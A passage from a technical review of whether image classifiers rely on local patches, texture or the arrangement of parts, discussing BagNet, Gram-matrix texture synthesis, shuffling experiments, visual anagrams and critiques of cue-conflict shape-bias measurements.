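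Vision transformers are even harder to divide up, because their patches exchange information in every layer. *SAP-ViT* (2026) splits a transformer's class score among the patch descriptions in its last layer, but can only approximately trace this evidence back to the input.

BagNet's maps do not show which pixels inside a patch mattered, because the network processes each patch as nonlinearly as any deep network does. A map for a single class can also be misleading, because the decision depends on differences between classes. If a patch gave a score of 6 to both "bicycle" and "clock", it would appear bright on the bicycle map but have no effect on the choice between the two.

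Exact maps are most useful for catching shortcuts. In one X-ray, MedicalPatchNet wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and the patch scores traced the tube. Three standard explanation methods also highlighted the tube, but less clearly.

### Do other networks work like BagNet?

BagNet's accuracy shows that ImageNet photographs contain enough local evidence for good classification, but not that other networks use only that evidence. A classifier that counts wheels and one that checks for two wheels joined by a frame would give the same answers on ordinary photographs of bicycles, so their accuracy would not distinguish them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue more generally that two systems may reach similar accuracy by very different strategies.

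Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with other networks in several ways, including correlating its logits with those of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. They rightly call this only a first hint, because any two accurate classifiers will agree to some extent by giving high scores to the correct class. They also found that BagNet-33 and the other networks tend to do badly on the same classes, but this has the same problem, since some classes may just be hard.

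They also tested whether other networks depend on the same parts of an image as BagNet. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that BagNet's heatmaps ranked as most important, about 13 per cent of the image, and measured how much probability another network still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means that the map found places that mattered more to that network. They repeated the test with several attribution methods, which calculate the important places from inside the tested network. DeepLIFT was the best of these methods, and BagNet-17 gave the best of the BagNet maps.

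| Network tested | Probability left after masking by DeepLIFT | Probability left after masking by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

BagNet-17 found the parts of the image to which all four networks were sensitive better than a method with full access to their workings. This is good evidence that the networks depend on the same parts of the image, but weaker evidence that they use those parts in the same way. Masking the wheels would impair both a network that adds up wheels and one that relies on how they are joined.

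Their masking test for additivity gets closer to strategy. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit for image $x$, and let $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ be changes to separate parts of the image. In a BagNet with patches $q$ pixels wide,

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

provided that the changes are more than $q$ pixels apart. No patch then contains two of them, so the loss from making all the changes together equals the sum of the losses from making each one alone.

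In the bicycle example, suppose that masking a wheel reduces its score from 6 to 0. The logit falls by 1.5 when one wheel is masked and by 3 when both are, so the separate losses add up to the joint loss. A network that needed only one wheel would lose nothing when one was masked and perhaps 3 when both were, so its separate losses would add up to 0. A network that needed both wheels might lose 3 whether one or both were masked, and its separate losses would then add up to 6.

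Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together, which hid about a quarter of the image. They correlated the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. In VGG-16 the two were closely correlated once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts of the image hardly interacted. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

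A high correlation between the joint loss and the sum does not show that they are equal. The correlation would be perfect even if the joint loss were always exactly half the sum. Additivity also does not imply that a network ignores arrangement, because a network that weighted each patch by its position would pass the same test. Separate evidence on arrangement exists for VGG-16, which loses fairly little accuracy on images that keep their local statistics but not their layout.

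In the results for deeper networks, interactions between distant parts of an image grow as the networks become more accurate. One would not expect this if the paper's boldest claim were the full explanation, that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features systems mostly through "better fine-tuning" of much the same strategy. The proposal in the paper's discussion section is more cautious, that many networks follow a bag-of-features strategy at least in part. Eric Jang, a machine-learning researcher who reviewed the paper on his blog in 2019, warned against concluding that deep networks are nothing more than BagNets. He quotes two explanations from Brendel and Bethge for how ResNets and DenseNets behave. These networks may use larger local features, or they may combine local features less linearly.

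The shuffling results of Burgert and colleagues also suggest that ResNet-50 depends on more image information than BagNet does. ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy with the smaller tiles, although each was large enough to hold one of BagNet-33's patches. The false edges between tiles may explain part of the loss, but ResNet-50 probably relies on features larger than 33 pixels, on their arrangement, or on both.

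Changing a few pixels, sometimes just one, can change a network's answer, even if the network only averages scores from separate patches. If one of 100 patches gives "clock" a score of 1,000, it adds 10 to the clock logit and can outweigh all the others. Xiang and colleagues built their defence around this weakness, detecting and removing abnormally large local scores before adding up the rest. The same weakness makes one of Jang's arguments for global processing less convincing, because he infers from such changes that the network must be combining information across the whole image.

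Jang's more useful suggestion is to treat BagNet as a baseline. If a large network does hardly better than a BagNet on some task, there is little evidence that it benefits from combining distant parts of the image. If it does much better, it must be using something that the BagNet doesn't, but that could be better small features. BagNet's score is a lower bound on the score achievable with patches of a given size, since a better-trained network limited to the same patches might do better.

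## How far ordinary networks ignore the arrangement of parts

BagNet's design prevents it from using the layout of its patches, but an ordinary network could use layout, so only experiments can show how much it does. The simplest experiment is to shuffle the tiles of a photograph, as Burgert and colleagues did, but the result is hard to interpret. The joins add false edges, and a cut may go through an eye or a wheel, so accuracy can fall even if the network never used the layout. Accuracy can also stay high because a single tile is large enough to show a whole face, with its parts still in place.

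### Gram matrices and texture synthesis

One way round these problems is to generate a new picture that has the same local features as the original in different places. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They summarised each layer's response in a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features is active at the same positions:

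$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

As before, $F_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $p$. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix does not record where each feature appeared.

Take a layer with two features and four positions. The rows of $F$ are the features and the columns are the positions:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\3&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}5&7\\7&10\end{pmatrix}$$

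The diagonal entries are 2² + 1² = 5 and 3² + 1² = 10, and the remaining entry is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Moving whole columns carries both features along together and leaves the matrix as it was:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&2\\0&1&0&3\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}5&7\\7&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Moving feature 2 on its own changes the matrix, because the two features no longer coincide:

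$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&3&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

If feature 1 responds to dark spots and feature 2 to yellow fur, moving the columns rearranges pieces of leopard skin, while moving feature 2 alone separates the spots from the fur.

To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues ran the source picture through VGG-19 and stored the Gram matrices of several layers. They then ran an image of random noise through the same network and measured the mismatch

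$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_l\frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}-\hat G^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $\hat G^l$ is the new image's matrix, $N_l$ and $M_l$ are the numbers of features and positions in layer $l$, and $w_l$ sets how much that layer counts. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the algorithm gradually changes the pixels until the matrices nearly match. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses this method, with a slightly different weighting of the layers.

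Matching only the first layer produces little more than coloured noise, but matching all layers up to the fourth of VGG-19's five pooling layers produces textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method sometimes fails on very regular patterns such as brick walls. When the source is a photograph of an object, the result keeps pieces of the object but loses their overall layout. Including deeper layers preserves larger pieces, because receptive fields are larger in those layers.

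The method retains more information about position than its formula suggests. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, which restricts which features can lie next to each other. The method also retains some information about absolute position. One source picture had a yellow label near its bottom left corner, and the label reappeared there in the synthesised versions. Gatys and colleagues traced this to features that are active only along the image border, possibly because the network pads its input with zeros.

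*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) obtained good textures from a single layer of random filters, so convincing textures are not evidence that training has given a network a texture-like representation. Gatys and colleagues had earlier concluded that learned features were crucial, because synthesis failed when VGG-19 had random weights. A more informative test is how a trained network classifies the synthesised pictures.

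### VGG on texturised photographs

Brendel and Bethge applied the method to ImageNet photographs and tested VGG-16 on the results. Its top-5 accuracy was 79.4 per cent, against 90.1 per cent on the originals. They say that the change makes the task much harder for people, though they give no human score. Like AlexNet, VGG-16 has final layers with separate weights for separate positions, so its design did not guarantee that it would tolerate the change.

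The texturised pictures may still contain large pieces of an object, because the method matches Gram matrices up to VGG-19's fourth pooling layer, where each unit has a receptive field 124 pixels wide, more than half the width of a 224-pixel image. The pictures also suit the VGG family particularly well, since the method preserves the statistics of VGG features. Brendel and Bethge could not repeat the test on ResNets or DenseNets because the synthesis does not work with them. They suggest this may be because distant image parts interact more strongly in these networks.

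Gatys and colleagues had earlier found something similar by training a new linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. It reached 87.7 per cent top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. The result shows that the positions of the deepest features hardly matter for naming the object. It doesn't show whether the features themselves depend on the arrangement of parts, because units in that layer have receptive fields 268 pixels wide, larger than the image, so a single feature could respond to an entire object with its parts in order.

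### Scrambled silhouettes and jagged contours

A black silhouette has no texture, so only its contour can identify the object. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) used silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19 had ranked the correct label among its top five for all six. The researchers made one version of each silhouette by rearranging its parts while keeping most of the local curves, and another by giving it a sawtooth edge while keeping the overall outline. Ten students wrote down what they saw in the scrambled silhouettes, and ten others wrote down what they saw in the jagged ones. Both groups also saw 24 intact silhouettes of other objects, mixed in with the altered ones.

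| Version | VGG-19 (top five) | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts scrambled | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The paper's abstract gives human accuracy on scrambled shapes as 28 per cent, which matches neither of the detailed figures.)

VGG-19 missed only one of the scrambled silhouettes, a shirt, and it came close, with "sweatshirt" among its top five labels. Scrambling did have some effect, since the network gave the correct label on average 2.26 times as much probability for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones. For silhouettes with a sawtooth edge, the corresponding ratio was 58.73.

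VGG-19 probably failed on the jagged silhouettes partly because it treated the sawtooth edge as evidence of curly fur, since its wrong answers often included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. The edge added a misleading local cue as well as removing the useful ones, much as the joins between shuffled tiles do. The score of 0 out of 6 therefore shows that local contour had a very strong influence on the network, though the network may still have had some information about the overall outline.

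Another silhouette in the study, a bear drawn mostly with straight lines and no added teeth, supports the same reading. People had no trouble recognizing it, but VGG-19's leading answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", all of which are objects with straight edges.

The test used only six silhouettes, which the researchers chose because VGG-19 already recognised them. The human task was also harder in one respect, because people had to produce a name while the network had five guesses from a fixed list. Human performance varied a lot between objects. With unlimited time, eight of the ten students identified the scrambled violin and none identified the scrambled hammer. I expect the contrast between people and VGG-19 to hold with more pictures, but these figures don't estimate its size precisely.

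### Shuffling features inside the network

Researchers can also shuffle the features inside the network instead of the image, which avoids creating false edges in the picture. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) did this in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*. They inserted a random shuffle before each of the later convolutional layers of VGG-16, and trained and tested the network on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and fall into 100 classes.

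| Convolutional layers shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.10% |
| Last 4 of 13 (about 30%) | 74.07% |
| Last 7 of 13 (about 53%) | 71.44% |
| Last 10 of 13 (about 77%) | 57.05% |

VGG-16 can learn to do without spatial information in its late layers, but ordinary training makes it depend on that information. The small losses of 0.03 and 2.66 points occurred when the shuffle was present throughout training. When Fan and colleagues trained VGG-16 normally and shuffled the last 30 per cent of layers only at test time, accuracy fell to 23.49 per cent, slightly worse than a simple network with one hidden layer.

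This seems to contradict the good performance of VGG-16 on texturised photographs. Differences in datasets and scoring may explain some of the discrepancy, but the two procedures also destroy different things. Fan and colleagues shuffled every feature map separately, which is like moving feature 2 on its own in the example above. Spots and fur that belonged together end up in different places. Texture synthesis keeps them together because the Gram matrix records which features occur together. VGG-16 may therefore tolerate moving whole parts much better than breaking each part into its features.

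Receptive fields explain why the retrained network lost so little accuracy. When seven of the 13 convolutional layers are shuffled, the first six stay intact, and in the standard VGG-16 design a unit in the sixth has a receptive field 32 pixels wide, the full width of a CIFAR image. The network could therefore compare parts as needed before the first shuffled layer. With only three intact layers, the receptive field is 10 pixels wide and accuracy drops by 17 points. For full-size ImageNet pictures, Fan and colleagues report results only for networks with the last 2 to 10 per cent of layers treated, where accuracy changed by about one point at most.

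Position in the late layers does matter for locating objects. In a detector that draws a box around each object, shuffling positions in the last feature-extracting layer doubled the share of predictions with the right class but a badly placed box, from 14.2 to 28.4 per cent. The share with the wrong class rose only from 12.5 to 14.6 per cent.

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) controlled the size of the parts before scrambling them. They trained base networks with receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide on 224-pixel images, then froze the weights. Each base network passed its features to a follow-up network that could combine them across the whole image. The features arrived either in their original positions or in a random rearrangement that stayed fixed throughout training. The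 rearrangement moved all the features at a position together, so features that occurred together still did. If the follow-up network gained more from intact features than from rearranged ones, it must have learned something from their layout.

The arrangement of features helped the follow-up network classify images, but how much it helped depended on the type of picture. On 75,471 hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes, the network greatly improved on base networks with small receptive fields, and it improved less when the features were rearranged. On ImageNet and a collection of animal photographs, it improved slightly with intact features and not at all with rearranged ones. A control network that added depth but could not combine positions improved only slightly, so the extra layers were not the main cause. Convolutional networks can therefore learn spatial relations from ordinary training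 with class labels, and they do so most when surface detail is missing.

The distances were modest. Even for sketches, there was little effect from widening the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, a width at which it covers about 4 per cent of the image. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks captured global shape. Their result is consistent with the silhouette experiments, where networks relied strongly on local information, but not with the stronger claim that convolutional networks cannot represent relations among features.

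Scrambling also affected some ImageNet classes far more than others, which an average accuracy for "shuffled ImageNet" does not show. The researchers scrambled the features of an 11-pixel base network at test time and compared each class's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, with its score before scrambling. Some classes kept 91 per cent of their score and others only 5 per cent. Zebras, brain corals and rapeseed were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts lost the most.

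A network that needs only a small piece of an image does not necessarily ignore how the parts are arranged. In the same study, Farahat and colleagues repeatedly cropped each picture, each time keeping three quarters of its width and height, to find the smallest piece that a network could still classify. Networks with large receptive fields could classify smaller pieces than networks with small receptive fields. A large feature can respond to a particular combination of details, such as a zebra's face, and one such combination may be enough to classify the image. The networks that need the smallest pieces may therefore make the most use of spatial relations within them.

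### Transformers and the order of patches

A vision transformer already divides its input into patches, so one can shuffle them without cutting any. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) notes that shuffling the patches is equivalent to shuffling their position markers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared three families of transformers with convolutional networks and found that the transformers were more robust to shuffled patches.

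The comparison is biased towards transformers, though. If the tiles line up with a transformer's patches, every patch is an intact piece of the photograph. A convolutional network also applies its filters across the joins, so it responds to the false edges there. The same problem affects a test in which Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the patches at random. DeiT-S, a small transformer, still classified 70 per cent of the images correctly, while a ResNet-50 of similar size managed 0.1 per cent. Half of the photograph was still visible, so a score that close to zero suggests that the black squares themselves disrupted the ResNet.

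Leaving out the position markers during training gives a cleaner measure. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) did this with MoCo v3, a method that trains a network without labels. A linear classifier was then trained to identify ImageNet classes from the network's output. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent with fixed position markers, 76.1 per cent with learned ones and 74.9 per cent with none. A transformer without markers receives no information about the order of its patches, so that information added no more than 1.6 points under this training.

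Even without position markers, a transformer differs from a BagNet because it can compare the contents of all its patches. It could give extra weight to a wheel when another patch contains a bicycle frame, or perhaps even use a line that continues from one patch into another to work out which patches were neighbours. Its answer doesn't depend on the order of the patches, but it need not be a sum of independent pieces of evidence. The transformer can also use the arrangement of pixels inside each patch.

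Relying on features that survive rearrangement can make a network less robust. In the work on negative augmentation, a transformer was trained entirely on images that had been altered by patch-based operations such as shuffling but kept their original class labels. It learned features that were useful on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it was less robust on corrupted and unusual images.

### Visual anagrams

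The tests so far mostly compare an intact picture with a damaged one. Doshi and colleagues instead use anagrams, in which both arrangements are complete pictures. These are made with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model calculates one correction that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf, for example, and another that would make the second look more like an elephant, then combines the two.

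A network cannot tell the two pictures apart by counting patches, but it might do so using only the edges formed where patches meet, which differ between the pictures. BagNets provide a check because they can see small regions across these joins but not the overall layout. Guessing would get about one of the test's 72 pairs right.

| Network | Training | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|---|
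| BagNets | Class labels | 1.38–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 77.78% |

The best networks scored almost as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Transformer architecture alone does not explain the high scores. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 have much the same design and similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.35 and 74.96 per cent), yet SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right.

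Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. This is plausible, but the effect of the objectives is hard to separate from that of the training data, because DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. The anagrams are also painted in black on grey, and a network trained mainly on photographs may fail on them because of their style. The pair then counts as wrong even if the network can use layout.

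Better evidence comes from restricting which patches can exchange information within a given layer of a transformer. DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches up to two steps away, but hardly changed when each could draw only on more distant ones. ViT-B/16, which scored lower, depended less on long-range exchange.

In ResNet-50, the internal responses to two pictures made from the same pieces remained more alike than the responses to two pictures of the same animal, right up to the final layer. In EVA-CLIP, this held only in the early layers. By the end, its responses to pictures of the same animal were more alike, and sharing the same pieces no longer made any difference. This is hard to explain by painting style alone.

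The newest networks in the study date from 2025, so the scores do not cover the latest multimodal systems. The anagrams also test only whether a network can name a single object, so word order and relations between objects need separate tests. A model trained on images and text might recognise a horse and a cart from the arrangement of their parts and still confuse "a horse on a cart" with "a cart on a horse".

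### Which networks fit the description

Transformers without position markers completely ignore the arrangement of parts, and BagNets ignore it almost completely, except at the joins between patches. Among ordinary networks, VGG comes closest to this, but only when fairly large parts are moved. Breaking up the features within a part seriously impairs its recognition.

ResNet-50 fits less well, since its accuracy held up when large tiles were shuffled but not when small ones were. Its low anagram score suggests that it makes limited use of global layout, so "insensitive to the arrangement of large parts" is a fair description for many classes, but a poor one for water towers and locomotives. Transformers trained on class labels seem similar, except that they can combine evidence from distant patches even when the order of those patches matters little.

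DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP do use the arrangement of parts. They fail on some anagrams, but they recognise far more pairs than they could by counting local features alone. Since SigLIP and an ordinary label-trained transformer can share nearly the same architecture, insensitivity to arrangement seems to depend more on how a network learned than on its architecture.

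## How preference for texture over shape is measured

Shuffled tiles and anagrams test whether a network relies on layout. Testing whether it prefers texture to shape requires images in which the two indicate different classes, like the cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images, which are still the most widely used set for this test.

### The cue-conflict experiment

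The images combine pictures of 160 objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, with pictures of 48 textures, three per category. The categories are five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). The animal textures are usually patches of skin or fur. For manufactured things, the researchers used pictures of many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. They kept only object and texture pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because a network that cannot recognise a texture cannot show a preference for it.

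They merged the pictures by style transfer, which extends the texture synthesis described above. The algorithm still matches the Gram matrices of the texture picture, but it also keeps the new image's deeper feature maps close to those of the object picture. The full set has 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories. In 80 of them, shape and texture come from the same category, so the analysis uses only the other 1,200.

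The study involved 97 people across nine experiments, but only ten saw the cue-conflict images under neutral instructions. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback processing in the brain. Observers then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks were all trained on ImageNet, so the researchers mapped its 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example.

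| Observer | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue.

Ten other people, told to go by shape, gave almost the same answers as the neutral group. Another ten, told to ignore shape and click on the texture's category, still showed a substantial shape bias. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of the networks trained on ImageNet, so the bias is not specific to ImageNet.

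### Retraining on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on texture because the training photographs allowed it, so they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting training set, Stylized-ImageNet, surface appearance no longer indicates the class. They used a different style-transfer method than for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks.

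The repainting removed much of the local information that BagNets use. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached 70.0 per cent top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0 per cent when trained and tested on stylised ImageNet. ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9 to 79.0 per cent. The 33-pixel BagNet still reached 48.9 per cent on stylised images, so the repainting left a fair amount of useful local shape.

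Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. Its architecture had not changed, which is strong evidence that convolutional networks do not have to prefer texture.

Retraining made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its first guess was right 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard ResNet-50. A third network, trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones, reached 76.7 per cent. Using it instead of the standard network as the basis of an object detector raised the detection score on one benchmark from 70.7 to 75.1.

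The paper's title also claims better robustness, but the results for this are more mixed. On a benchmark of 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, the standard network had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. Training on both ordinary and stylised images reduced the score to 69.3, but training on stylised images alone, which raised shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, gave 77.3. Variety in the training images may therefore explain the improvement better than shape bias does.

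### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network gives 240 shape answers, 560 texture answers and 400 others on the 1,200 images. Its shape bias is 240/(240 + 560), or 30 per cent, though only 20 per cent of all its answers (240/1,200) followed shape. A much worse network, with 24 shape answers, 56 texture answers and 1,120 others, would also score 30 per cent.

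A program that guesses randomly among the 16 categories will pick the shape's category about 75 times and the texture's category about 75 times, giving it a shape bias of 50 per cent. This is closer to the human score than the score of any of the four networks in the table. A texture-biased network can therefore raise its shape bias by getting worse at recognising things.

This would matter little if nearly all answers matched one of the cues, but Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. Researchers also summarise the 16 categories in different ways. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes the median of the category scores, so a category with a few usable answers counts as much as one with dozens. Small differences between papers' scores may therefore not be meaningful.

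### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the images as well as the forced choice. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so an answer that counts as "texture" may rest on something else. It also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that averages over positions gets far more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The people in the original study clicked on icons, which were small silhouettes that may have biased them towards shape.

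The original study partly supports the second objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks showed less texture bias on these images, as expected if textured backgrounds had inflated it, but the images also differed from the others in other ways.

Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They selected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tends to preserve strong edges. They suppressed shape by shuffling tiles, in a three-by-three grid for global shape and a six-by-six grid for local shape, and they suppressed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and each saw a given photograph in only one version. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead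 of icons, and could also click "not clear".

The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each observer achieved on the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | Tiles shuffled, 3 × 3 | Tiles shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
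| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in how the network was trained, and the modern recipe more than doubles the accuracy that remains after the finer shuffle. The vision transformer does about as well as the modern ResNet-50, so these results give little sign that transformers are inherently better at shape. CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, comes closest to people in every column except greyscale, where EfficientNet is slightly closer.

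Burgert and colleagues stress that preferring a cue is different from depending on it. As an invented example, suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, and in a photograph of a cat the outline contributes 4 points to "cat" and the fur contributes 6. No other class gets more than 3. If someone smooths the fur away, "cat" still scores highest with 4 points. If someone replaces the fur with elephant skin worth 6 points, "elephant" beats "cat" by 6 to 4. This network prefers texture but can classify the cat without it. The same could be true of ResNet-50, which followed texture in 78 per cent of its usable answers to the cue-conflict images and kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was weakened. A network can also depend on a cue in ordinary photographs but seldom follow it when it conflicts with another cue.

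The suppression results do not fully justify the claim that these networks rely on local shape much more than on texture, because the two treatments differ in strength. The smoothing left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Stronger smoothing does not easily fix this, because it can also remove much of the shape. A box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, left 19 per cent of the texture but only 36 per cent of the shape.

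The choice of photographs adds to the doubt, because most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. The network could probably lose some of the evidence in them and still classify them correctly. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues together, and performance was best when shape was the one left. That supports their view, but the treatments have the same weakness in this test.

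### Cleaner images and a different score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people can recognise the cues in the original images. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They did the same with a new image set, REFINED-BIAS.

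| Images | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The low value of 0.29 casts some doubt on the human results in the original experiment. If people often cannot tell which texture a picture has, they will seldom name the texture's category, even if they would prefer to go by texture. This difficulty might also explain why the group told to go by texture failed to do so. Almost everyone recognised the texture photographs before style transfer, so the transfer seems to cause the problem. It can also obscure the shape, as in one image with the outline of a keyboard and the texture of an elephant, where the keyboard has almost disappeared.

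The new set has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture. The pictures present each cue as purely as possible.

Kim and colleagues also changed the scoring to allow all 1,000 classes that an ImageNet network can choose from. The usual procedure considers only the few classes in the test, so a network that ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second is scored as answering "cat" if rabbits are not in the test. Under the usual rule, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks recognised the shape in the old images 20 per cent of the time and the texture 30 per cent of the time. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the figures were 4 and 21 per cent. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 40 per cent under the usual rule and 16 per cent with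 all classes allowed, so the scoring rule alone can greatly change the measured bias.

The new score uses the rank of the correct label in the network's full list, and gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\text{shape sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct shape label for picture $i$, and $N$ is the number of pictures. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way from the ranks of the texture labels. If the correct shape labels rank first, second and fourth on three pictures, shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. If the texture labels rank second, fourth and second on the same pictures, texture sensitivity is 0.42. Shape preference is then 0.58/(0.58 + 0.42) = 0.58. A network that is bad at both cues can have the same shape preference, but both its sensitivities will be lower.

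With the new pictures and score, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 0.77 to 0.49. The classes, pictures and scoring all changed, so the second figure should not be treated as a correction of the first. The researchers also chose material in which both cues would be about equally easy to recognise, which pushes results towards the middle. The new test measures how well a network recognises each cue when it is clear, not which cue it would favour if both were clear and in conflict.

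The new benchmark is more convincing for detecting misleading gains. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the network, produced a larger shift towards shape on the old images than methods intended to encourage the use of shape, but it had no significant effect on the new ones. Kim and colleagues had assumed that it should have none, so this result is weak support for their benchmark. But Doshi and colleagues found much the same with their anagrams. Both stronger adversarial training and a method that silences all but the most active units in each layer raised the shape bias without changing the anagram scores.

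Reducing numerical precision gives an even clearer case. When Kim and colleagues cut the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, accuracy fell and shape preference on the old images rose, but sensitivity to both cues fell on the new images. This is roughly what we would expect from the random-guessing example, since a texture-biased network's shape preference drifts towards 50 per cent as its answers deteriorate.

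The change of test also affects whether shape bias goes with accuracy. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found a moderate correlation of 0.45 between the two across 624 ImageNet-trained networks. On the old images, however, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate networks leaned towards shape when they shared the same training but had different architectures, and towards texture when they were all ResNet-50s with different training. On the new benchmark, the more accurate ResNet-50s were more sensitive to both shape and texture.

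### What remains of the original claim

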